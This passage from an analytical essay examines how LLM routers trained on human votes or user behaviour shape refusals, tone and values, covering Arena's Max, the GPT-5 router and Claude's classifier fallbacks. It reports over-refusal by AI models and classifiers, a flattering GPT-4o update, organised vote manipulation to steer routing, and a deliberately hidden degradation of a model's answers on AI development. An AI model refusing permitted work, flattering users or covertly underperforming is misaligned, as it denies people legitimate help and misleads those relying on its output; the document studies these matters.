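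Another assumption was that voters agree with one another. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when they don't. It defines hidden context as anything that affects a vote but is missing from the training data, such as who the voter is. For a router, the discarded answers are also hidden context.

They proved that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to such votes ranks the alternatives by their Borda count, which is the average chance of being preferred to the other alternatives. For a router, the alternatives are the $M$ models in the data:

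$$\text{Borda}_m(q) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_j P(m \text{ beats } j \mid q)$$

The proof assumes unlimited votes, spread evenly over all pairs, and a scoring function flexible enough to fit them. Under those conditions, its result is a more exact description of what a vote-trained router learns than average reward is.

The two rankings agree when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every alternative, but they can disagree badly when a few people care a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose that 20% of users are low-income and the information is worth 10 points to each of them, while it wastes time worth 1 point for each of the other users. The average benefit is 1.2 points, but 80% of users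 would vote against including the information. A router trained on these votes would avoid a model that mentioned the grants.

Collecting more votes wouldn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They also note that, under a Borda count, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. An organised group could try to steer a router's traffic this way.

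Their experiments show how mixed criteria affect refusals. They trained reward models on a dataset in which half the comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. They then tested whether each model scored a safe or a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt higher. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of prompts, the one trained only on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the one trained on both, with no record of which criterion applied, for 25.1%. Votes on a public website mix criteria in the same way, since some visitors may reward caution and others may punish it.

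Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by predicting a range of possible scores for each answer and judging the answer by the bottom of its range. With one version of this method, the rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. An operator could score models in a similar way, so that a model most people like but a few strongly object to would lose some of its advantage.

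### The objection that a router never sees an answer

Ong and colleagues distinguish routing from reward modelling because a reward model judges a finished answer, while a router has to choose a model before any answer exists. Prompt-to-Leaderboard makes a similar distinction.

A router and a reward model do work from different information, but this matters for the argument only if rewards are unpredictable before the answer exists. There are two reasons to think they might be. A model might react erratically to small details of a prompt. Reward models also learn only to compare answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could add 5 to all its scores on one prompt and subtract 3 from all its scores on another without getting any comparison wrong. If these shifts were arbitrary, nobody could predict a model's average reward from the prompt.

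Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested this on 4,000 prompts, split equally among general chat, instruction following, maths and coding. Five Llama and Gemma models answered each prompt 32 times. Three reward models scored the answers, and the researchers averaged the 32 scores to get each model's average reward for each prompt. They converted each prompt into 1,024 numbers, fitted a linear formula to half the prompts and tested how well it predicted average rewards on the other half. The table gives the share of the variation that the formula explained. Each range covers the five models, and a negative figure means the formula did worse than guessing the average.

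| Reward model | All prompts | General chat | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.30 | −0.21 to 0.18 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.12 |

Average reward is therefore partly predictable from the prompt, more so in general chat, the category closest to the parent's question, than in maths. The researchers don't know why the scores are predictable at all, given that the scores for each prompt could be shifted arbitrarily. One guess is that reward models learn to give refusals low scores whatever the prompt, which would put different prompts on a common scale.

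Predicting rewards differs slightly from predicting which model wins, so the researchers compared two ways of forecasting the winner for each pair of models. The first trained a classifier directly on which model's answer had won, much as RouteLLM does. The second predicted each model's average reward separately and picked the model with the higher one. The two were almost equally accurate, so in this setting a router that learns from wins gains little over one that predicts average rewards.

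The reward predictor also traded quality against cost about as well as Zooter on the same pool, and both routers beat using any one model for everything. The researchers conclude that Zooter probably succeeds because average rewards are predictable. Their method also worked when they replaced the reward models with an answer key for multiple-choice questions, so the same kind of router will favor correct answers or popular ones depending on the scores used to train it.

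This is good evidence against the objection, but it has an important gap because reward models decided the winners in these tests, and human votes are messier. Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, provides some evidence from people. It trained a reward model on millions of its visitors' votes to score each answer, and says the model predicts human preferences 8% to 10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5. According to its news page, Arena began using the reward model in July 2026 to rate new models before enough people had voted on them. This turns scores for answers into scores for models, as the derivation does.

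Zooter's results help to measure how much quality is lost by choosing a model before seeing its answer. Lu and colleagues also ran all six models on every query and had QwenRM, the reward model used to train Zooter, pick the best answer. This method came top on 67% of 26 test sets, compared with 44% for Zooter and 31% for Llama 2 Chat, which they treat as the best single model. By average rank, another single model, WizardLM, did slightly better than Zooter. So a router only approximates its reward model's choices, but it runs one large model per query instead of six.

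The blurring affects values too. In the refusal example, a system that saw both answers and always preferred an answer to a refusal would refuse only when both models did, or 3% of the time. The cautious model would still write more than a fifth of the replies, because its answers are as good as the permissive model's. The router refuses 5% of the time and never uses the cautious model. Users lose that model's refusals, along with its tone and moral judgments on the prompts it would have answered. A reward model that ranks finished answers can reject a model's refusals and keep its other answers, but a router that chooses in advance has to accept or reject the model as a whole.

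### What training can do that selection cannot

In the refusal example, no router can bring refusals below 5%, because the permissive model refuses that often. Training has no such floor. If a company trains a model to maximise average reward minus $\beta$ times a standard measure of how far it has moved from the original, the ideal result is

$$P_{\text{new}}(a \mid q) \;\propto\; P_{\text{old}}(a \mid q)\, e^{r(q,a)/\beta}$$

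so each answer becomes more likely the higher its reward. Take the permissive model with a refusal 1.39 below an answer. With $\beta = 1$, its refusals fall from 5% to 1.3%. Training would reduce the cautious model's refusals from 60% to 27%, and to less than 1% with $\beta = 0.25$. This formula describes a perfectly trained model, and real training only approximates it.

Training with a reward model can produce a new model, while a router can only send prompts to models that already exist. In a 2024 experiment, LMArena (now called Arena) used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to generate 128,000 answers to 8,000 prompts. Different reward models each picked the answers they scored highest, and the researchers trained a separate version of the model on each set of choices. They then put the versions on Chatbot Arena, where people compared them in 12,190 votes.

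With $M$ models in the pool, a router can therefore make any particular answer at most $M$ times as likely as it would be under an even split. Training, by contrast, can make a once-rare answer the usual one, including answers that exploit flaws in the reward model, such as flattery that scores well without helping anyone. A router can't create such an answer, but if one model in the pool already flatters people and they vote for it, the router will send that model more traffic.

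Selection can also remove a behaviour from a service. If only one model in the pool would tell the parent that a fifteen-year-old has some claim to privacy, and voters slightly prefer the other models' answers, a router could send every such question to the others, so that no parent reads that argument. The model would be unchanged and would still give the argument when tested separately.

### Arena's Max

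Arena now runs a large router of this kind called Max, which it launched on February 4, 2026, according to its news page. Max uses more than 5 million votes to predict which model will handle each prompt best, then sends the prompt to that model. Its pool contains models from several companies, including Claude Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Thinking, according to a report on longform.social. Later models from those three families had very different refusal rates in RefusalBench, so a router with a pool like this can substantially change what users get.

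Arena entered a version of Max on its own leaderboard under a code name. It came first with a score of 1500 and led in every major category, including coding and maths. Arena doesn't explain in its announcement how it trained Max, but a router that learns from votes and then wins the most votes behaves as the derivation predicts. On standard benchmarks with fixed answers, which Arena had not specifically optimised Max for, it only matched the top models.

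A second version also takes speed into account. It scored 1495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Arena made this version the default for people who chat on the site without voting, so votes in one part of the site now help determine which models answer people in another. In May 2026 the company extended Max to search, images and web design, and in October to agents, where it says Max matches the best models at 37% lower cost.

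According to routing shares published by Arena, Max sent 62% of prompts that include an image to one OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Chat. Sending the other 38% elsewhere raised Max's score by 12 points. On Arena's scale, a 12-point lead means winning about 51.7% of votes. Max therefore sent more than a third of these prompts to other models, with whatever norms those models have, for an advantage that a user would rarely notice.

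The votes also affect the models in the pool. LMArena (2026) said in January that OpenAI, Google and xAI all use its evaluations to improve their models for production use and for users' preferences. If a company trains its model to refuse less because refusals lose votes, and Max then prefers the models that refuse least, the same preference has shaped the answer twice. Max can also choose only among the models that were available when Arena last trained it. If every model in the pool has been trained to avoid a behaviour that voters dislike, Max can't offer that behaviour to users who want it.

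## What votes and user behaviour teach a router to favour

If a router is trained on votes, the norms it passes on depend on what voters reward. Researchers have measured how voters respond to refusals and to several aspects of style, mostly using votes from Chatbot Arena, the site that supplied RouteLLM's data. Companies can also train routers on what users do, such as switching to another model, but these signals are harder to interpret.

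### How voters treat refusals

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which a visitor typed one prompt, read two answers and voted. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The classifier was right on 88% of the answers held back for testing.

The labels sort refusals by reason. An ethical refusal cites a concern such as harm or the law, or simply declines a request such as hacking a computer. A technical refusal cites a limitation, such as having no access to today's gold price. A disclaimer raises either kind of concern but still attempts the task.

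Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, lost 51% and tied 41%. Technical refusals won 16% and normal answers 36%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with normal answers. Leaving out ties, ethical refusals lost 86% of all their comparisons, slightly more than the 80% in the earlier example of the cautious and permissive models.

Length explains little of why refusals lose, although refusals tend to be short and voters like long answers. After adjusting for length, similarity to the prompt and which model wrote the answer, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

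Only 2.7% of the answers were ethical refusals, so they have little effect on a model's overall rank. If a model refused 5% more of all prompts than its rivals, its win rate would fall by about 2 points. But a router can score models separately for each query. On a topic where a model refuses 60% of prompts and its rivals refuse 5%, the same penalty per refusal would lower its win rate by about 20 points.

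Voters were a little more forgiving of ethical refusals when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt. The tool flagged 30% of the prompts that drew these refusals, and refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of comparisons, against 7% for the rest. Their win rate rose to 15% for illegal activity and 17% for hate, though the hate category contains just 41 refusals. The unflagged prompts included jokes and questions about cheating in video games, so much of the penalty falls on what many people would call over-refusal. But refusals of flagged prompts still lost nearly four times as often as they won, so a router trained on votes on flagged prompts alone would also learn to avoid refusals.

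Users respond better to refusals that are longer or include an explanation. In Pasch's data, a refusal that was longer by one standard deviation had a win rate about 9 points higher. In an experiment described in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding explanations to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but people were still more satisfied with hallucinations (made-up answers) than with refusals. A router trained on such ratings would favour a model that makes up an answer over one that refuses when it can't answer.

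People's ethical judgments of a refusal may also depend on whether they got help. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, the type of reply explained 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's motive explained 0.04%. Refusals might therefore still be penalised if voters were asked to pick the more ethical answer.

### How AI judges treat the same refusals

Human votes are slow to collect, so developers often have a model label the comparisons instead. In a companion study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, compare the Chatbot Arena answers. Each judge received the prompt and both answers without the models' names, and picked a winner or a tie.

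People declared far more ties than the judges did, which makes the raw win rates hard to compare. The table therefore leaves out ties and gives the share of the remaining comparisons that each type of answer won.

| Type of answer | Human voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Technical disclaimer | 43% | 47% | 45% |
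| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The judges roughly agreed with people about everything except ethical refusals. People liked these refusals least of all, while both judges preferred them to technical refusals. Pasch suggests that the judges treat an ethical refusal as a sign of good behaviour because they were trained to follow safety guidelines. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it against other explanations.

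Even GPT-4o usually preferred an answer to a refusal. If two models wrote equally good answers, a router that ignored cost would therefore send traffic to the one that refuses less, whether people or GPT-4o had labelled its data. The labeller matters when the stricter model has some other advantage. Take the earlier pair again, in which the cautious model refuses 60% of a certain type of prompt and the permissive one 5%. Suppose that a refusal beats an answer as often as the table suggests, and let $x$ be the share of votes the cautious model wins when both models answer. With GPT-4o's labels, the cautious model's overall win rate is

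$$0.38x + 0.57 \times 0.38 + 0.02 \times 0.62 + 0.03 \times 0.5$$

which reaches 50% when $x$ is about 67%. It could win the traffic by writing clearly better answers. With human votes, 0.14 replaces 0.38 as the refusal's chance of winning, and the total stays below 50% even if voters prefer every answer the cautious model writes. The calculation is rough, because the table covers comparisons with all types of answer, but it shows how a change of labeller could send a whole category of prompts to a different model.

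Ong and colleagues made this kind of change when they added GPT-4's judgments to RouteLLM's human votes, but they did not measure its effect on refusals. If GPT-4 judges refusals as GPT-4o does, the improved router also penalised them less.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, and that the judges put style ahead of both safety and factual accuracy. A judge can reward the language of a careful refusal without being good at recognising harm, so AI judges should not be assumed to be the safer choice in general.

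Developers can also handle refusals separately. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on how people react in real chats, for example by thanking the model or saying that the problem is solved. An AI judge checks whether the model refused and whether the request was harmful, so that developers can identify justified refusals that annoyed the user. The judge's instructions count sexual content as harmful, along with violence and hate speech. In Pasch's data, however, refusals of sexual prompts won only 5% of comparisons, though there were just 42 of them. When voters dislike refusals that the judge's instructions would justify, someone has to decide whether to follow the voters or overrule them.

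### Length, formatting and warmth

Scale AI, which supplies training data, collects votes inside a chat application. It occasionally shows users an answer from their current model beside one from another model, with both names hidden. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

To separate style from substance, Scale AI adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

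$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \sigma\big(\beta_1 - \beta_2 + \gamma \cdot \phi\big)$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the models' scores after the adjustment, $\phi$ lists the differences between the two answers in length, formatting and loading time, and $\gamma$ is the effect of each difference on the vote. When Scale AI fitted this formula to its votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

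A router trained on raw votes has no such term, so if a model usually writes at length, the votes it gains that way become part of its score. Roughly, the router learns

$$\text{score}_m(q) \approx \beta_m(q) + \gamma \cdot \bar{\phi}_m(q)$$

where $\bar{\phi}_m(q)$ is the model's typical style on queries like $q$. A user who wants a two-line reply could be sent to a talkative model because earlier voters liked long ones.

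Chatbot Arena's own analyses also suggest that style and tone affect votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, which then ran the site, adjusted for length and formatting to find out why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and the ranking changed. LMArena's later *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also adjusted for the number of emojis and each answer's tone, rated from very negative to very positive. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

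These adjustments can overcorrect. Arena notes that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with real quality. A model that works through a reasoning problem step by step writes a longer answer and is more likely to get it right, so removing the effect of length would also remove some of the credit for quality. Arena said it hoped to run randomised trials that vary length and formatting directly.

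Adjusting votes for sentiment treats warmth as a matter of style. If the parent from the earlier example gets a sentence of sympathy before the advice, that sentence may be a large part of what makes the answer good for someone worried about a son who disappears at night. An operator who adjusts for sentiment has decided that warmth shouldn't count, rather than letting voters set the level of warmth by training on their raw votes.

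An answer can warmly tell the parent that secretly reading the messages is a bad idea, or approve the plan in a flat tone. LMArena's ratings cover only tone, so they can't show whether voters reward being told that they are right. If voters do, a router would learn to send questions like the parent's to whichever model agrees most readily. Correcting for sentiment would remove only the part of this preference that shows up as a cheerful tone.

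### Who votes

Scale AI checks that its voters are real people with one account each, and reports their demographics. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. About 89% have a college degree, and more than half have an advanced or professional degree. By region, 32% are from Asia, 25% from North America, 20% from Europe and 9% from Africa, and 65% write their prompts in English. English made up an even larger share of RouteLLM's Chatbot Arena data, at 81%, followed by Chinese at 3%.

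People with little schooling, older people and speakers of most languages therefore have little influence on the scores. This matters only if their preferences differ from those of most voters, which the voter statistics don't measure. Chatbot Arena's voters also choose to visit a site for comparing chatbots, and Pasch warns against assuming that they represent ordinary users.

Some of the people an answer affects never vote on it. When a parent compares an answer that explains how to read their son's messages with one that defends his privacy, only the parent votes. Likewise, when someone asks for help with a fraud, the victims have no vote. Votes measure whether the person asking was pleased, so they don't capture the protection that a refusal often gives other people.

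A few votes can also change the order of closely ranked models. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the smallest change that would put a different model first. Reversing three carefully chosen votes was enough, as was adding nine. Random changes barely affected the overall ranking. The experiment concerns a leaderboard, but a router that scores models from the same votes could shift traffic between nearly tied models after similarly small changes.

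### Whether people stay after a refusal

User behaviour covers many more people than voting does, because every user leaves a record, but it is harder to interpret. Someone who stops writing after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated the effect of a refusal on whether the user sends another message. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared the two cases in logs from 15 models, adjusting for the prompt's content and a moderation tool's rating of its risk.

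The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by between 3 percentage points (GPT-4o) and 17 (the original GPT-4). The other six showed no clear effect, including GPT-4.1 mini, where the estimate was close to zero. The method assumes that nothing else about a prompt affects both whether the model refuses and what the user does next. A hidden sign of a jailbreak attempt could violate that assumption.

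For one group of GPT-3.5 users, refusals were associated with an 8-point increase in further messages. The estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request. An operator who counted further messages as success would reward the model for frustrating these users. Whether refusals lower a model's score on a behavioural signal therefore depends on the users as well as the models' behaviour.

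### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI's GPT-5 router, released in August 2025, chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness.

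OpenAI lists the signals without weights, so how much each one mattered is unknown. The switching signal could lead a router to favour one model's values over another's. Suppose the fast model declines to help the parent, who then switches to the reasoning model and gets instructions. The switch looks like evidence that such questions need more reasoning, although the parent only wanted a different answer. A router trained on many such cases could send questions about monitoring children to whichever model is more willing to help. Since both models came from one company, the difference in their norms may have been small.

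After GPT-5 launched, users complained that they had lost favourite models, which some had treated as therapists, friends or romantic partners, and developers complained of worse performance, Fortune (2025) reported. Many blamed the router, but the loss of the old models was a separate decision. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and several others from consumer accounts on launch day, with no transition period, according to Willison (2025). Within days, it restored GPT-4o for paying users. The protest shows that many people cared which model answered them, but it is weaker evidence about how well the router chose.

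OpenAI removed automatic switching for Free and Go users in December 2025, saying it wanted "to maximise choice", according to the release note quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still select the reasoning model themselves. Gizmodo attributed the change to cost-cutting in its headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

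A third explanation is that people disliked waiting. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, and the number of daily ChatGPT users had suffered. OpenAI's release note contains none of these figures. The explanations are compatible, since the company has little reason to pay more for slow answers that drive people away. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught users why a slower answer can be better.

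If the account of falling use is right, the company let a measure of user behaviour override the router's training. The router could learn from whether answers were correct that a question needed more thought, but the company judged the whole system partly by whether people came back.

Votes and behaviour also seem to conflict over speed. In Scale AI's comparisons, slower answers did slightly better after adjusting for other differences, perhaps because people took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But those voters had already agreed to compare two answers, while a ChatGPT user with a simple question can leave. Scale AI also found that reasoning modes helped Claude models on hard prompts but made little difference on the much more common easier ones, so most people may have had little reason to wait.

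OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 models from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). GPT-6 is now the default, and the model a person gets depends on their subscription rather than on a prediction about their query.

### Do these preferences move traffic?

The studies of votes show that Chatbot Arena's visitors punish refusals and that voters there and at Scale AI reward certain styles. The way routers trained on those votes work suggests that they send more traffic to permissive or talkative models, but the studies don't establish this, and the inference could fail in several ways.

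A router might be too crude to learn voters' preference about refusals. At most about 5% of Pasch's comparisons contained an ethical refusal, and RouteLLM's routers learned about tiers of models rather than individual models' habits. If the strong tier contained both strict and lenient models, the votes on their responses to risky prompts would partly cancel, and the router would learn little about refusals. RouteLLM's matrix-factorisation router did send nearly all harmful requests to the more compliant weak model, but the evidence conflicts on whether it learned this from its training votes.

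Some indirect support comes from economics. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) fits a model of user choice to Chatbot Arena votes and uses it to estimate market shares. Companies with proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. With the same refusal policy imposed on every model, the proprietary models could gain market share. A router that predicts the same choices should shift its traffic in the same direction, though the study simulates users choosing models and does not include a router.

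The best defence of training on preferences is that people often prefer an answer because it is useful. About 70% of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data were responses to prompts that the moderation tool classified as harmless. A router that sent those prompts to a more helpful model would be working as intended. Longer answers can also be more complete, and formatting can make them easier to read.

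Correctness data can limit the influence of popularity on a router where questions have right answers. When Ong and colleagues trained their matrix-factorisation router on votes alone, it had to send 45% of MMLU questions to GPT-4 to recover half of the quality gap between GPT-4 and Mixtral. Adding about 1,500 questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, cut this to 35%. A small amount of such data can therefore make a large difference on similar questions.

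But training on correctness doesn't offset the penalty that votes put on refusals. An ordinary answer key gives a refusal no credit, so it also pushes the router away from models that refuse. Unless the scoring penalises errors, an honest "I don't know" gets no more credit than an invented answer. The parent's question has no correctness signal at all. A router trained like GPT-5's would have to learn how to handle such questions from user preferences and model switching, at least where it can't generalise from questions with right answers.

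Researchers could test the inference directly by training several copies of one router on the same prompts and the same pool of models, changing only the labels. One copy would learn from the original human votes. Another would learn from the same votes, but with a tie recorded whenever one model refused and the other answered, which removes the penalty on refusals but keeps every prompt. Further copies could use GPT-4o's labels or votes adjusted for style. Pasch has released the refusal classifier, so the relabelling would be fairly easy for any set of votes that includes the models' responses.

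The researchers would run each router on new prompts, including risky requests and moral questions without right answers, and compare which models it picked at the same average cost. They would also collect every model's answer to every prompt, to measure how the router's choices changed refusals, tone and verdicts. If the original votes shift traffic toward permissive models, that shift should shrink in the copy trained with ties. About 400 risky prompts per router would be enough to detect a change from 50% to 60% in the share sent to one model, whereas Kassem and colleagues used 50 harmful prompts.

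The researchers could do all of this offline, without exposing users to risky answers. Testing behavioural signals would be harder because it requires live users. Kireyev points out that an experiment on refusal policy means deliberately answering requests that the policy would refuse, and that switching to another provider's model changes ability, style, speed and cost as well as refusals.

*RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) describes an existing site that compares routers using real users' votes. Several routers each pick a model for a visitor's query under the same budget. The two models with the most picks answer, the visitor votes without knowing their names, and each router that picked one of them gets credit or blame. Researchers could enter the differently trained copies there, excluding the most dangerous prompts. They would have to record refusals and moral verdicts as well as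 votes, because votes alone would make a router that had learned to avoid unpopular refusals look like a better router.

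## Routing on sensitive content, in ChatGPT and Claude and in tests

Routers built for cost and quality affect values by accident. Xue and colleagues surveyed existing designs and found that they differ mainly in how they predict each model's quality and cost. Some systems route for safety, but only to choose a filter. SafeRoute, for example, checks easy inputs with a small filter and hard inputs with a large one. OpenAI and Anthropic went further and changed which model answers a message based on the message's topic, OpenAI to get a more careful model and Anthropic to get a less capable one.

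### Emotional messages in ChatGPT

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which the system detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. The change would apply "regardless of which model a person first selected", according to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). This extended the GPT-5 router, which already chose between fast and reasoning models for cost and quality.

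OpenAI's reason for routing sensitive conversations to its reasoning models was that they followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to trick. Those results are a good reason to expect fewer dangerous answers, but they are weaker evidence that a distressed person would feel better understood, since a model can follow every rule and still seem cold.

By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system with a broader trigger. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for such topics. He said the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

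A single conversation could therefore mix two models' norms. Suppose the parent from the earlier example has chosen GPT-4o and asks how to read the son's messages, and GPT-4o explains how. The parent then writes, "I lie awake every night terrified that he'll be hurt." GPT-5 answers that message and suggests talking to the son instead. The next message, about installing the app, goes back to GPT-4o. The parent gets contradictory advice with no obvious sign that two models gave it.

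Many paying users were angry. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they complained on Reddit of "silent overrides" and said the model menu no longer gave them a real choice. They could not turn the routing off. According to The Decoder, a user called Lex tested the system and found that it often sent harmless emotional or personal messages to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness also triggered the switch. A second model seemed to handle requests that might be illegal. These were one person's tests of a system still under trial, but the results fit Turley's broad description.

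The users complained that the router misjudged harmless messages, which better detection could fix. They also complained that OpenAI overrode adults' choice of model, which even perfect detection would not change.

There is a reasonable case for overriding a user's choice of model in an emergency. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. A person in crisis who has grown attached to such a model may be the least likely to choose a safer one. This argument is strong for acute distress, the case OpenAI first announced, but much weaker for someone who mentions a bad day at work.

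OpenAI and Turley gave no figures on how many messages the router moved, how often it was wrong or whether users were better off. OpenAI said a later update to ChatGPT's handling of psychosis, self-harm and emotional dependence reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. That figure measures a change to how the model responds, so it doesn't show what routing achieved. The reduction leaves 20% to 35% of the earlier failures, which could be a small share of all responses, so it doesn't support heise online's conclusion that more than 20% of responses still fell short.

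### Flagged requests in Claude

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It has the same capabilities as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved customers can use, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic considered those capabilities dangerous in cybersecurity and biology, so it added classifiers that check every request. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The user saw a notice, and a label on the response named the model, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Constellation Research.

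When a request to the strongest model is blocked, Anthropic sends it to a weaker one, which it calls a fallback. This reverses the order of a cascade, which tries weaker models first. Opus is useful as a fallback because it has less knowledge and so, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), can't give a malicious user as much help. Users may also still get an answer, which a plain block would rule out.

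Anthropic later extended the system to other models. The table shows which model takes over, based on Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Flagged subject | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
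| Frontier AI development | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |

The second model can block the request too. Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of the harmless protein-design prompts on the RefusalBench leaderboard. A protein designer could therefore easily trigger both models' safeguards.

A fallback can also change which model answers questions on unrelated subjects. ChatGPT's switch lasted for one message, but Claude stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Suppose the parent asked Fable 5 in June 2026 about a pill found in the son's room. The biology classifier, a safeguard against biological weapons, flagged nearly everything about biology then, so Opus 4.8 would probably have answered. It would then also have answered the next question, about secretly reading the son's messages, and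 the parent would have received its view of a teenager's privacy instead of Fable 5's. The two models come from one company, so their views may be similar, but nobody has published a comparison.

The classifiers also check material the user didn't type, including files, web search results and Claude's memory of earlier chats. If the parent returns to Fable 5 while the flagged message is still in the conversation, the same classifier may trigger again.

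Anthropic deliberately made the first biology classifier very broad. It knew this would frustrate many legitimate users, but it estimated that waiting for a better classifier would delay the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier by rewriting the rules that define which content to block, consulting experts, and retraining the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and more of the clinical questions that doctors ask. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

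The new classifier would trigger about 150 biology fallbacks for every 1,000 under the old one. If it catches dangerous requests as well as the old one did, Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer roughly 850 of those 1,000 requests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, but gave no figure for how many it misses.

Users can turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. This gives users more control than ChatGPT's users had, because no other model answers without their agreement, but they still can't get Fable 5's answer to the flagged request. For developers who use Claude through its API, switching is off unless they set it up.

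Some restrictions also depend on who is asking. Vetted life-science organisations can apply for versions of Claude with looser biology safeguards, and security professionals can apply for a similar programme.

### Weakened answers about AI development

When Fable 5 launched, it still answered requests for help with frontier AI development, such as the infrastructure used to train large models, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers worse. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, calling the intervention "not visible to the user", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic.

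Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert limits appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for others.

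Anthropic first defended the policy as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. The day after the launch, Goldman reported that the company had apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and had decided to make the safeguard visible. These requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model, like the others.

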